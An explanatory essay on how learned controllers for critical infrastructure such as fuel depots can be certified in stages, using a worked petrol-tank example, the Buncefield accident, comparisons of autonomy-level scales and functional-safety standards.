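# Certifying learned controllers, stage by stage, to run critical infrastructure

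## What a learned controller is and why permission is granted in stages

A learned controller is a control program that has been trained to turn measurements into actions, rather than following rules written by an engineer. It may set the flow in a pipeline, the speed of a train or the temperature of a reactor, in principle with no human watching. Power, water, fuel, chemical, rail and nuclear operators have used automatic control for decades, but nobody can read a trained program line by line and check it against a specification. A company or regulator willing to let one run critical infrastructure can grant permission in steps. These begin with advice that a human is free to ignore and end, if the evidence ever allows, with unattended operation, in which no human watches continuously and the safety argument doesn't depend on anyone stepping in.

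### The control loop and the layers around it

Every controller works inside a control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the parts as sensors, a controller, and actuators such as valves, breakers and motors. The sensors measure the process. The controller compares the measurements with set points, the values the plant should hold, and computes commands, which the actuators carry out. Disturbances then shift the process, the readings change, and the loop repeats.

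In an invented example, a petrol tank has a cross-section of 500 square metres and overfills when the level reaches 15.00 m. A pipeline feeds it at up to 0.25 cubic metres a second, and a learned controller sets that flow to keep deliveries moving and to pump when electricity is cheap. If nobody is drawing petrol off, the level rises at full flow by 0.25 / 500 = 0.0005 metres a second, which is 3 cm a minute or 1.8 m an hour. At that rate an empty tank takes 8 hours 20 minutes to fill, and the last metre takes 33 minutes.

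Sensible designers back up the controller with other protections against overfilling. Basic control keeps the level in its normal range. If the level climbs too high, an alarm sounds and an operator has to act. If the operator acts too late or not at all, an automatic shutdown closes the inlet. If petrol still escapes, a bund (a wall around the tank) is there to contain it. Each layer needs time to work, so the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) advises setting alarm levels with the pumping rate and the operators' response time in mind. An alarm at 14.70 m on the example tank leaves ten minutes at full flow, which is not long if stopping the pipeline means telephoning another site. The layers also have to fail independently, because an alarm that uses the same gauge as the controller gives no warning when that gauge sticks.

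This happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, the official investigation report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in England and Wales, found that the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in, so the three alarms that depended on it did not sound. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. An independent high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it was inoperative. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody had fitted one, apparently because the installer's staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. The vapour cloud exploded just after 06:00 and injured more than 40 people. The bunds, the walls meant to contain spills, also leaked.

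Shortly before the explosion at Buncefield, the pipeline was delivering 900 cubic metres an hour, which equals the 0.25 cubic metres a second in the example. At that flow, a gauge frozen for two and a half hours would hide a rise of about four and a half metres in the example tank, and any controller relying on it would be working from a false level the whole time. Buncefield had no learned controller, so the accident is not evidence of how one would perform.

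### PID, model predictive control and learned control

The commonest controller is the PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, by Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), describes it as dominating regulatory control, the bottom layer that holds variables at their set points. A PID takes the error e, the gap between set point and measurement, and computes its command u by a fixed formula:

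u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The command is a weighted sum of the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. Only the three weights, or gains, need tuning, though tuning them well can be hard. An engineer can work out on paper what such a loop does with a stuck gauge. If the set point is 14.00 m and the reading freezes at 10.00 m, the error stays at 4 m, the accumulated term keeps growing, and the valve stays wide open until something else closes it. Because the engineer knows about this failure in advance, they can design a safeguard.

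Model predictive control, or MPC, adds a forecast. An engineer supplies an explicit model of the process. For the tank, the model is one line: the next level equals the present level plus the inflow multiplied by the time step and divided by 500. At each step, the program searches for the sequence of flows over the coming hours that costs least while keeping the predicted level under a limit. It applies the first flow, measures again and repeats the search. The limit is written into the problem as a number that anyone can check. Bloor and colleagues list MPC's difficulties as the computing effort when the choices are discrete, the handling of uncertainty, and processes that are strongly nonlinear.

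A learned controller is a trained function, often a neural network, that turns measurements into actions. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train one. Training starts with a more or less arbitrary policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state of the plant. The training program runs this policy, usually in a simulator, and gives each step a penalty that counts electricity use, late delivery and, much more heavily, overfilling. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions followed by a low total penalty more likely, and repeats this over a very large number of simulated fills. Bloor and colleagues describe the result as an approximately optimal policy reached "simply through sampling", with no need for a complete mathematical description of the process.

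Bloor and colleagues require that, at every time step, the plant stay inside its allowed region with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number. The usual framework for reinforcement learning with constraints typically enforces the constraints only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. For example, a controller whose peak level averages 13 m over a year of fills may still spill petrol one night. Standard reinforcement learning also has no built-in guarantee of stability. And if every simulated fill had a working gauge, nobody can work out from the training what the controller will do with a frozen one, so someone has to test it.

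A tank this simple hardly needs learning, and MPC would probably be enough, but the example keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger where a good model costs too much to build, or where the process and the prices around it change over similar periods, so that a choice made now has consequences hours later. Learning can also be combined with conventional control. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) describes using reinforcement learning to tune a PID controller, which leaves the engineer with the familiar formula and a few numbers to inspect.

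The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, distinguishes automation from autonomy. It defines automation as a system that acts on a specific task according to pre-defined, prescriptive rules. The NRC's example is a reactor protection system, which actuates when a process parameter passes a defined limit. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. By these definitions, a PID loop and a high-level switch are automation, even if they have run for years without human intervention.

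Whether a controller's logic is learned is separate from how much a human has to do, though the word "autonomy" is used for both. The NRC notes that not all uses of AI are autonomous, and its notional autonomy levels are based on how much a system relies on human intervention or oversight. A learned controller that only recommends a flow to the tank operator therefore has a low autonomy level, even though its logic is trained.

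### What certification asserts, and to whom

Certifying a controller means making a statement that someone else will rely on. The statement can be checked only if it specifies who is accountable for it, what is claimed, which exact version of the controller it covers, under what conditions, and to whom it is made. For the tank, the depot operator might assert to the safety regulator that version 3.1 of the flow controller meets the agreed limit on overfills when filling this tank with petrol at no more than 0.25 cubic metres a second and with a working independent shutdown.

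Version and conditions deserve more care with a learned controller than with a PID, because retraining can change the whole mapping at once. The conditions can be narrow. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give an example in which evidence about a vehicle's safety monitor belongs to one "operational slice": city streets, daytime, dry road, a junction with traffic lights, 10 to 15 metres a second, software version 5.2. The same junction in a different speed band is a different slice. Controllers that keep learning in the plant are harder still to assess, because the version under assessment changes as it runs. Bloor and colleagues describe one such method for bioprocesses, which trains a policy on an approximate model and then continues the training on the real process.

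A certificate and a licence are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product meets a named standard, and it may give little information about failure rates. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) notes that Western civil aviation regulators accept compliance with guidelines for good development practice and require no probabilistic demonstration about design faults in software. A licence is permission from a public authority to a named holder, with legally binding conditions. The NRC counts licences, including their technical specifications, among the few sources of its legally binding requirements, along with laws, regulations and orders.

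An operator's internal approval binds only the company. In the process industries, it is often a "management of change" review before anyone alters critical equipment. Buncefield's safety documents required such a review, but the COMAH Competent Authority found that nobody considered one when the switch on Tank 912 was replaced in 2004.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for two "legs" in such arguments: excellence in how the developers produced the system, and independent measures to build confidence in it, such as statistical testing. Somebody must then read the safety case, compare it with the plant and accept it before permission is granted. A contractor wrote the safety report for the Buncefield site, a similar document, and the company's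 board never scrutinised it. Parts of it turned out to be "aspirational", describing arrangements that did not exist on the ground.

### Why permission comes in stages

If the required safety is high enough, no practical trial can demonstrate it before the system enters service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a successful airliner type, which may make 100 million flights or more over its life, while flight tests before certification might supply about a thousand. A thousand flights are too few to support a prediction about 100 million, but combined with the assurance work done during development, they can support one about the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, the longer record can support a prediction about the next six months with more aircraft.

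Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and formalize it mathematically. The assessor estimates the probability of no accident over a stated amount of future operation, rather than a failure rate for all time, and lets operation grow only as fast as that probability permits. A learned controller usually goes through three steps. In shadow mode, it computes actions on live data but the plant does not carry them out, so a wrong action does no harm. In advisory mode, it recommends actions that a human can refuse. In closed-loop operation, its commands reach the plant without anyone approving each one, at first within tight limits and under supervision. Each step limits the damage from a mistake and produces a record that informs the next.

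A second reason to start small is that the assessment made before operation may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, both of which had passed through costly safety processes. Starting small keeps such an error from affecting the whole fleet, or every tank on the site, at once.

The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) disputes this reasoning. It argues that using only a run of mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that phased releases of software updates have the same flaw. The objection seems right about relying on a clean record alone. A controller that overfills the tank once in a thousand fills would get through a hundred-fill trial without overfilling about nine times in ten. The talk proposes that confidence grow with the safety case,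 so that each stage has to support the argument for why the system is safe, and a clean record is not enough. Near misses help here because they are more common than accidents. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends tracking them during road tests, along with the mishaps that the human operator prevented.

### Evidence gathered with a human present

As those prevented mishaps show, the main difficulty is that the early stages yield evidence about a controller and a human working together, whereas unattended operation removes the human. Suppose the operator of the example tank cuts the flow at 14.40 m, when 20 minutes remain before an overfill at full inflow. An analyst can't tell from the log whether the controller would have cut the flow by itself in that time, because the operator's action changed everything that came after. Salako and Muhammad describe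 the same problem in a car, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. The analyst has to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Simulation can do this, but the answer depends on the model used and may not be definitive.

Operators also help in ways that logs don't record. The supervisors at Buncefield lacked reliable information, so they brought a small alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. A learned controller tested in that room would have benefited from the clock, but would have lost that help once the operators left.

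*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a worked example of how much old evidence should count when autonomous vehicles move to a new operating context. Confidence that the vehicles meet the safety target starts at 0.8, and they complete 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context. Without evidence from the old context, conservative confidence is then 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it to about 0.899. Further old evidence adds almost nothing, because the limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including how far the change of context can be trusted.

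Even that modest gain depends on a favourable change, because adverse scenarios made up 14% of the old context and only 9% of the new one. Removing the operator is an unfavourable change wherever the operator was catching errors, and it is hard to see what would justify a similar degree of trust after that change. An assessor can at least require the supervised stages to log every human action alongside the command the controller was issuing at that moment, so that the controller isn't credited with the operator's successes.

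## Writing the autonomy levels

An assessor can separate a controller's record from its operator's only if somebody wrote down in advance what each was supposed to do. An autonomy level specifies that division of work for one function: who decides, who acts, who watches and who takes over. Several industries have scales of autonomy levels that a certifier can borrow from, but copying a number isn't enough, because the scales measure different things and the same number can stand for nearly opposite arrangements.

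### The scales a certifier can borrow

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) introduced a widely cited scale for how a person and a computer could share control of remotely operated submersibles. Its ten levels run from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the human, and they cover only choosing an action and, from level 5, carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, widened this to four stages of work, each of which can have its own level. If a gauge sends readings to an operator who does everything else, the first stage is highly automated and the other three are manual. The 2000 paper did not provide scales for the added stages, according to the *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*. In that report, TRL, a British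 transport research company, reviewed existing scales and wrote a new one for construction machinery.

The railway Grades of Automation specify whether a driver, an attendant or automatic equipment performs each of four tasks: starting the train, stopping it, closing the doors and dealing with disruption. The levels used by the car industry, which come from the engineering society SAE, also cover the fallback (who or what takes over when something fails) and the operating envelope (the conditions in which the system is designed to work).

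Gamer and Isaksson, researchers at the control-system maker ABB, adapted the car levels for industry in a 2018 opinion piece. They separate levels 0 to 2, where a human stays in active control, from levels 3 to 5, where the human's role is passive at most. *Symbiotic autonomy in the process industry*, from the control-system maker Yokogawa, also numbers its levels 0 to 5 and adds a stage in which several autonomous plants cooperate. The NRC published five notional levels for nuclear power in 2023. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the three modes of working that AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, uses instead of numbered levels.

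| Scale | Levels, from least to most automatic | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1: the human does everything. 2: the computer offers all the options. 3: it offers a few. 4: it suggests one. 5: it acts if the human approves. 6: it acts unless the human vetoes in time. 7: it acts, then informs the human. 8: it informs the human only if asked. 9: it informs the human only if it so decides. 10: it ignores the human | Who chooses, and what the human hears about it |
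| Parasuraman and colleagues | A separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out | Which part of the work is automatic |
| Rail Grades of Automation, from TRL | 0: a driver does everything, without automatic protection. 1: the same, with automatic protection. 2: the train starts and stops automatically; a driver does the rest. 3: an attendant replaces the driver. 4: all four tasks are automatic | Who does each of four named tasks |
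| SAE levels for cars, from TRL | 0: the driver does everything. 1: the system steers or controls speed. 2: it does both while the driver watches. 3: it drives, and a person takes over on request. 4: it drives and is its own fallback, in limited conditions. 5: the same, wherever a human could drive | Who drives, who watches and who is the fallback |
| ABB, from Gamer and Isaksson | 0: no autonomy. 1: decision support or remote assistance. 2: control for limited periods when a human asks. 3: control in certain situations, with people confirming or standing by. 4: full control in certain situations, with learning from past actions. 5: full control in all situations | Scope of the task and role of the human |
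| Yokogawa | 0–1: manual to semi-automatic. 2: automated under human supervision. 3: humans coordinate some autonomous components. 4: most subsystems run and coordinate autonomously in specific conditions. 5: the whole plant runs without people | How much of the plant runs by itself |
| NRC | 0: no AI. 1: AI guidance that would not affect plant safety or control. 2: a human vets and carries out recommendations that could. 3: AI decides and operates under human oversight. 4: AI operates without reliance on a human | Reliance on human oversight |
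| AI4REALNET, from Leyli-abadi and colleagues | AI-assisted full human control; joint human-AI decision-making; full AI-based control | How human and AI share the work |

The same level number means different things on different scales. At level 4 on the oldest of these scales, the computer suggests one action and waits. At rail's grade 4, the train needs nobody on board. A level 4 car provides its own fallback, so nobody has to be ready to take over, but at Yokogawa's level 4 operators must take control whenever the specified conditions no longer hold. A company that tells its regulator it has "a level 4 controller" could therefore mean one that only suggests actions or one that runs with nobody in the control room.

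Words like "full" also mean different things in different scales. In AI4REALNET's full AI-based control, a human operator still directs a set of autonomous functions and must be able to take back detailed control after a fault, while the NRC's fully autonomous level has no such operator.

Two of the scales also tie autonomy to learning. ABB's level 4 system learns from its past actions, and the NRC's level 4 includes "intelligent adaptation". Read literally, both definitions exclude a controller that stopped learning before installation, even if it has since run reliably without supervision. That makes little sense, since such a controller is easier to assess than one that is still learning. A certifier should record the autonomy level and, separately, whether the controller continues to learn in the plant.

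### What one number hides

Suppose two depots each have a tank like the one in the example, and both describe their controllers as ABB level 3, with a person as the fallback. The first controller alerts its operator when the petrol reaches 12.00 m, which at full inflow leaves 100 minutes before the tank overflows. The second alerts its operator at 14.90 m, which leaves 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If the second operator is across the site, that is too little time for them to act as the fallback.

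Even the scales that mention time give no figure. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 allows the human "a restricted time to veto", and at SAE level 3 the person only has to be receptive to a request and respond appropriately. A single level for the whole system also doesn't specify whether the human or the machine notices a fault. TRL splits the fallback into judgement (deciding that something abnormal has happened) and intervention (taking over). In the middle arrangement the machine judges and the human intervenes, so the human can help only with faults that the machine detects. At Buncefield, the stuck gauge also kept the alarms from sounding, so a person in this role would have received no request to intervene.

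An autonomy level also doesn't specify the operating envelope. TRL compares a bus that shuttles between an airport terminal and its car park with a taxi that drives anywhere in a city centre. Both are SAE level 4, though the taxi needs far more capability.

Instead of a single number, TRL grades construction machines separately for observing (three levels), understanding (four), deciding (five) and acting (five), with three more levels for responsibility and fallback. The four stages alone give 300 combinations, far too many for a permit, though many are impossible. TRL excludes the impossible ones with a rule that is useful to anyone writing levels. A person or machine that gets no information at one stage can't take part in the later ones, so a machine without sensors, for example, can't stop an operator from making a dangerous move.

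### Writing levels for the tank

The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts automation into four categories in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025). It categorizes each task separately, on the principle that specific tasks are automated, not the aircraft. Assistive automation helps the pilot but can't do the task alone. Supervised automation does the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but the pilot may have to do the task instead in some conditions. Autonomous automation gives the pilot no way to do the task, so it has to behave properly in every possible operating condition.

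A tank is easier to make safe than an aircraft in flight, because closing the inlet puts it in a safe state within minutes. Filling can therefore run unattended within a limited envelope, as long as equipment closes the inlet whenever conditions leave that envelope. The depot can also keep a hand-operated valve, provided the safety argument doesn't depend on anyone reaching it.

Writing the autonomy levels takes five steps: splitting the plant into functions, naming who does what in each function, working out the takeover time, stating the envelope, and writing the condition that separates each level from the next.

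**Functions.** Filling the tank involves lining up the valves, measuring the tank level, setting the flow, noticing faults and stopping the flow in an emergency. The learned controller only sets the flow. An operator lines up the valves before each delivery, and the independent shutdown handles the emergency stop at every autonomy level.

"Human" and "system" are too vague here, so the document should name the specific people and equipment. If stopping the pipeline requires a call to another site, the dispatcher who answers is part of the takeover and belongs in the document. Under TRL's rule about information, an operator who is the fallback for a stuck gauge also needs a second, independent reading.

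**Takeover time.** Suppose drills at the depot show that an operator away from the control panel needs 3 minutes to reach a screen, 5 to compare the two gauges and 7 to have the dispatcher stop the flow. At full flow, the level rises 45 cm in those 15 minutes, so the alert must come no later than 14.55 m. An alert at 14.70 m would be too late for this operator.

A frozen gauge is worse, because the alert may never come. A separate checking program can compare the gauge with the pipeline's flow meter and raise the alarm when they disagree by 30 cm, which takes 10 minutes at full flow. The operator can then save the tank only if the level was low enough when the gauge froze:

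15.00 − 0.03 × (10 + 15) = 14.25 m

Running at half flow raises the limit only to about 14.47 m. The checking program still needs 30 cm of disagreement, which now takes 20 minutes to build up, so the only gain is that the level rises less during the operator's 15 minutes.

**Operating envelope.** For the autonomy levels at which the controller sets the flow, the depot might limit operation to petrol, this tank, a flow of no more than 0.25 cubic metres a second, and a tank level between 2.00 and 14.00 m. The upper limit leaves a margin of 25 cm, or a little over 8 minutes, when the gauge freezes. TRL recommends listing information conditions alongside physical ones, so the envelope should also require a working flow meter, two working gauges and, wherever the takeover depends on it, an open telephone line to the dispatcher. Each condition needs a person or device to detect when it is no longer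 met.

Each task needs its own envelope. TRL's example is an excavator that can safely drive across a steep slope but would tip over if it dug there. Similarly, a controller permitted to fill the tank needs separate permission to empty it.

*Autonomous systems*, Isaksson and Gamer's follow-up five years after their first article, suggests that levels 4 and 5 may become widespread at some industrial sites before they do in cars, because mines and process plants are fenced off and staffed by safety-trained people. This is a vendor's view, and it is plausible for haul trucks, whose main hazard is whatever enters their path, but a fence does not protect a process plant from a sticking gauge.

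**Separating conditions.** The example tank needs four levels.

| | Advisory | Supervised closed loop | On-call closed loop | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Two gauges and the flow meter, shown at the panel | The same | The same, also sent to the operator's handset | Two gauges and the flow meter |
| Decides the flow | Operator, after seeing the recommendation | Controller | Controller | Controller |
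| Sets the flow | Operator | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| Watches | Operator, continuously | Operator, continuously | Checking program, which alerts the operator | Checking program |
| Takes over | Operator, already in control | Operator, on their own judgement | Operator, when alerted | A PID loop if the gauges agree; otherwise equipment closes the inlet |
| Takeover time | 12 minutes to compare gauges and stop the pipeline | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | The equipment's measured response time |

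Advisory mode ends as soon as a command can reach the valve without a person entering it. If the controller's command takes effect after two minutes unless the operator objects, the system is operating in closed loop, because the flow changes even when the operator has stepped out.

Operation changes from supervised to on-call when the depot's rules allow the operator to look away during a fill. It is no longer on-call when the safety argument holds even if nobody answers the alert. An assessor can test for this second boundary by removing the operator's response from the safety case and checking whether the remaining protections still meet the overfill target. The NRC's level 3 would cover both supervised and on-call operation, although only the supervising operator has to watch the fill.

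After writing the levels function by function, the depot has to review them together. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of many automated tasks can become a significant risk in itself. Suppose one on-call operator is the fallback for three such tanks, each on its own pipeline, and a fault triggers all three alerts at once. If the operator handles them one at a time, the third pipeline stops after 45 minutes. By then the level in its tank has risen 1.35 m, and if it started at 14.00 m, the tank has overflowed.

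TRL suggests describing a machine by its least automated fallback. A filling operation would therefore be classed as on-call if the controller sets the flow unattended but the frozen-gauge check depends on an operator's response.

### Objections to levels

Critics object that a numbered scale implies everyone should move up it. Marot, Rozier and colleagues, writing from inside the French grid operator RTE, make this objection in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020). They see the upper rail grades as aiming at autonomy, whereas they want tools that strengthen the human operator. Large critical systems need coordination, responsibility and accountability, and they think only humans can reasonably provide these at present.

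Vendors sometimes write as if the highest level of autonomy were the goal. Yokogawa, which sells the equipment, says progress towards industrial autonomy "cannot be stopped". Gamer and Isaksson are more careful and say the desired level depends on risk, benefits, liability and the maturity of the technology. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that no single division of work suits every application and that designers have to reconsider it for each one.

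The objection fairly describes how people use levels, but it isn't a reason to do without them. Moving up has a drawback, since the NRC says higher levels may require greater regulatory scrutiny. A depot that keeps someone on site all night for other reasons might gain little from moving from on-call to unattended filling, and could sensibly stay with on-call. Plants can also save a great deal of work without a learned controller. Isaksson and Gamer report that ABB's "one button start-up" for a Norwegian gas field saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to 10 hours, mainly by automating what the supplier and customer had learned over years of running oil and gas platforms.

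Marot and colleagues also object that the rail grades ignore teamwork, including teamwork among the operators in one control room. The FAA, however, regards automation as a tool, not a person, and advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can give people a wrong idea of what the system can do. Marot and colleagues call their tool an assistant, but they also warn against making it imitate a human, which brings their position closer to the FAA's.

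The teamwork objection is strongest where it concerns coordination. In AI4REALNET's joint mode, the human and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently, so each needs to know what the other is doing and when. That is hard to write as a level. If the operator and the controller may both move the inlet valve, both appear in the "sets the flow" row, and after an overfill it may be impossible to tell which of them set the flow. For a valve, it seems better to give control to one of them at a time and write down how it passes between them. Teamwork between people is simpler to include, as the dispatcher shows, but a form with columns headed "human" and "machine" has no place to record it.

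A deeper objection concerns the person in the "takes over" row. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, who traditionally remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The on-call operator at the tank has one of the growing class of jobs that the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

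One reply is to choose a middle level of automation, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes as a way to keep the operator involved and aware. However, Jamieson and Skraaning caution that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they report a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and real-life observations. So a level that records who is supposed to act doesn't show that they will manage it. The FAA says that proficiency depends on how often a pilot performs a task. For the tank, the 15 minutes should therefore come from drills with operators who haven't filled a tank by hand for months, because they are the people who will get the alert.

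### Certifying a maximum level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certifying the autonomy level itself. It covers AI agents, which are programs that use AI models and software tools to carry out tasks, and defines five levels by the user's remaining role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user and agent collaborate, and the user can take over any part of the work. At level 3, the agent leads and consults the user for advice. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs sign-off for a consequential action. At level 5, the user observes and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

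Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy level, regardless of its capability. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent has the means to do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. Likewise, a controller that may adjust the tank's flow by 5% and one that may open the valve fully can have the same autonomy level but very different chances of causing an overfill.

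An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and its environment. The developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case" to a third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company. The autonomy case would argue, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to reapply, perhaps by a faster route if the change was small.

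Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to find the least human help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. Suppose the required rate is 90%, and an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 84% when a user grants approvals and 93% when the user also gives advice. That agent would be rated level 3.

This test has a serious weakness for certifying plant controllers, because it may not distinguish a controller that needs help from one that waits for help. A poor controller that never asks before acting will fail often on its own, do better with a lot of assistance, and so receive a low autonomy level, even though it can act without approval. The certifier of a plant needs to know whether a command can take effect without approval, and can often find out by inspecting the equipment. For example, in advisory mode the depot can leave the controller disconnected from the flow valve,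 and an inspector can confirm this by tracing the cables.

Even a sound autonomy certificate is a poor guide to how much harm a controller could do. A controller that recommended overfilling the tank every night could be correctly certified for advisory mode, because it never operates the valve. The operator would have to refuse the recommendation to prevent a petrol spill, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that disengaged users may approve actions without real thought. They also note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. Conversely, they suggest that level 5 may be justifiable in a closed simulation that keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting the outside world.

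Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case. If the tank's safety argument relies on an operator approving every change of flow, the autonomy case can show that no change is made without approval. The depot still has to show that operators reject bad recommendations, for example by deliberately including some in the advisory trial and counting how many they accept.

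## Finding the rules that apply and setting the safety target

After a depot has written its autonomy levels, which define who sets the flow and who watches, it still has to decide how reliable each part must be. That depends on how much harm a wrong command could do and what else would prevent that harm. The depot therefore starts by deciding whether the learned controller is part of a safety function or only runs the process while other equipment provides the safety. A safety function is an action that equipment takes to prevent harm, such as closing the tank's inlet when the petrol level gets too high.

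### Inside or outside the safety function

The depot could let the learned controller decide both when to pump and when to stop before an overfill. Or it could let the controller set the flow and leave the emergency stop to a separate sensor and valve, which work whatever the controller does. To meet the overfill target worked out below, a controller doing both jobs would have to be nearly 900 times more reliable than the best an analyst may assume of an ordinary controller.

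The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the use of AI inside a safety function, the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and the use of AI to design safety functions.

TR 5469 divides these roles further into usage levels. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At level B, it only helps engineers develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separate enough to rule out indirect effects. With a separate shutdown, the tank's flow controller is at level C, because every time it lets the petrol rise too far, the shutdown has to work. If a depot claimed level D because no cable joins the controller to the shutdown, nobody would count those extra demands on the shutdown.

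Indirect effects are easy to miss. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, gives the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine plant and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often and the reactor trips with it, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often, even though the AI does not act on them directly.

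TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing functional safety standards, which cover equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. No known set of methods is enough for class III.

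A controller's class depends largely on whether anyone understands the process being controlled. ISO/IEC note that where a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the outputs, a model can be transparent and complete enough to meet functional safety requirements, but that people often use AI where no such relationship is known. A PID controller whose three gains came from reinforcement learning would probably be class I, because an engineer can analyse the finished formula. A neural network that sets the tank's flow is harder to classify. The tank's physics can be written as a one-line equation, which helps, but the network's response to a frozen gauge doesn't follow from that equation.

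The TS 22440 series will contain requirements, which its predecessor, TR 5469, does not. Part 1 sets them out, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, while Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC assigned the work to a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. In May, the catalogues still listed Parts 1 and 3 as projects. A depot can use the drafts to see what is coming, but it can't yet certify anything against them.

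### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries and fuel depots. The IEC, which publishes both, sells IEC 61511 as a set whose main requirements date from 2016, with an amendment from 2017 (IEC, 2026).

Both standards express the required reliability of a safety function as a safety integrity level, or SIL. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the SIL depends on the average chance that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, or all the time, the SIL depends on its average rate of dangerous failures per hour.

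| SIL | Low demand: fails when needed | High demand or continuous: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

An ordinary control system has no SIL, but the analyst still needs a failure rate for it. Under both IEC 61511 and IEC 61508, the analyst may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. IEC 61508 also requires evidence for the claimed rate, such as operating records, and requires the control system to be independent of the safety system. SIL 1 for continuous operation starts at the same limit, so a company that claims a better rate is in effect claiming a SIL and has to build and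 assess the controller as a safety system.

This figure is the best rate an analyst may claim for a learned controller, and the real rate could be far worse. In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also thought most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. They suggested that the reliability may have to come from the architecture, meaning the conventional equipment around the AI that limits what it can do.

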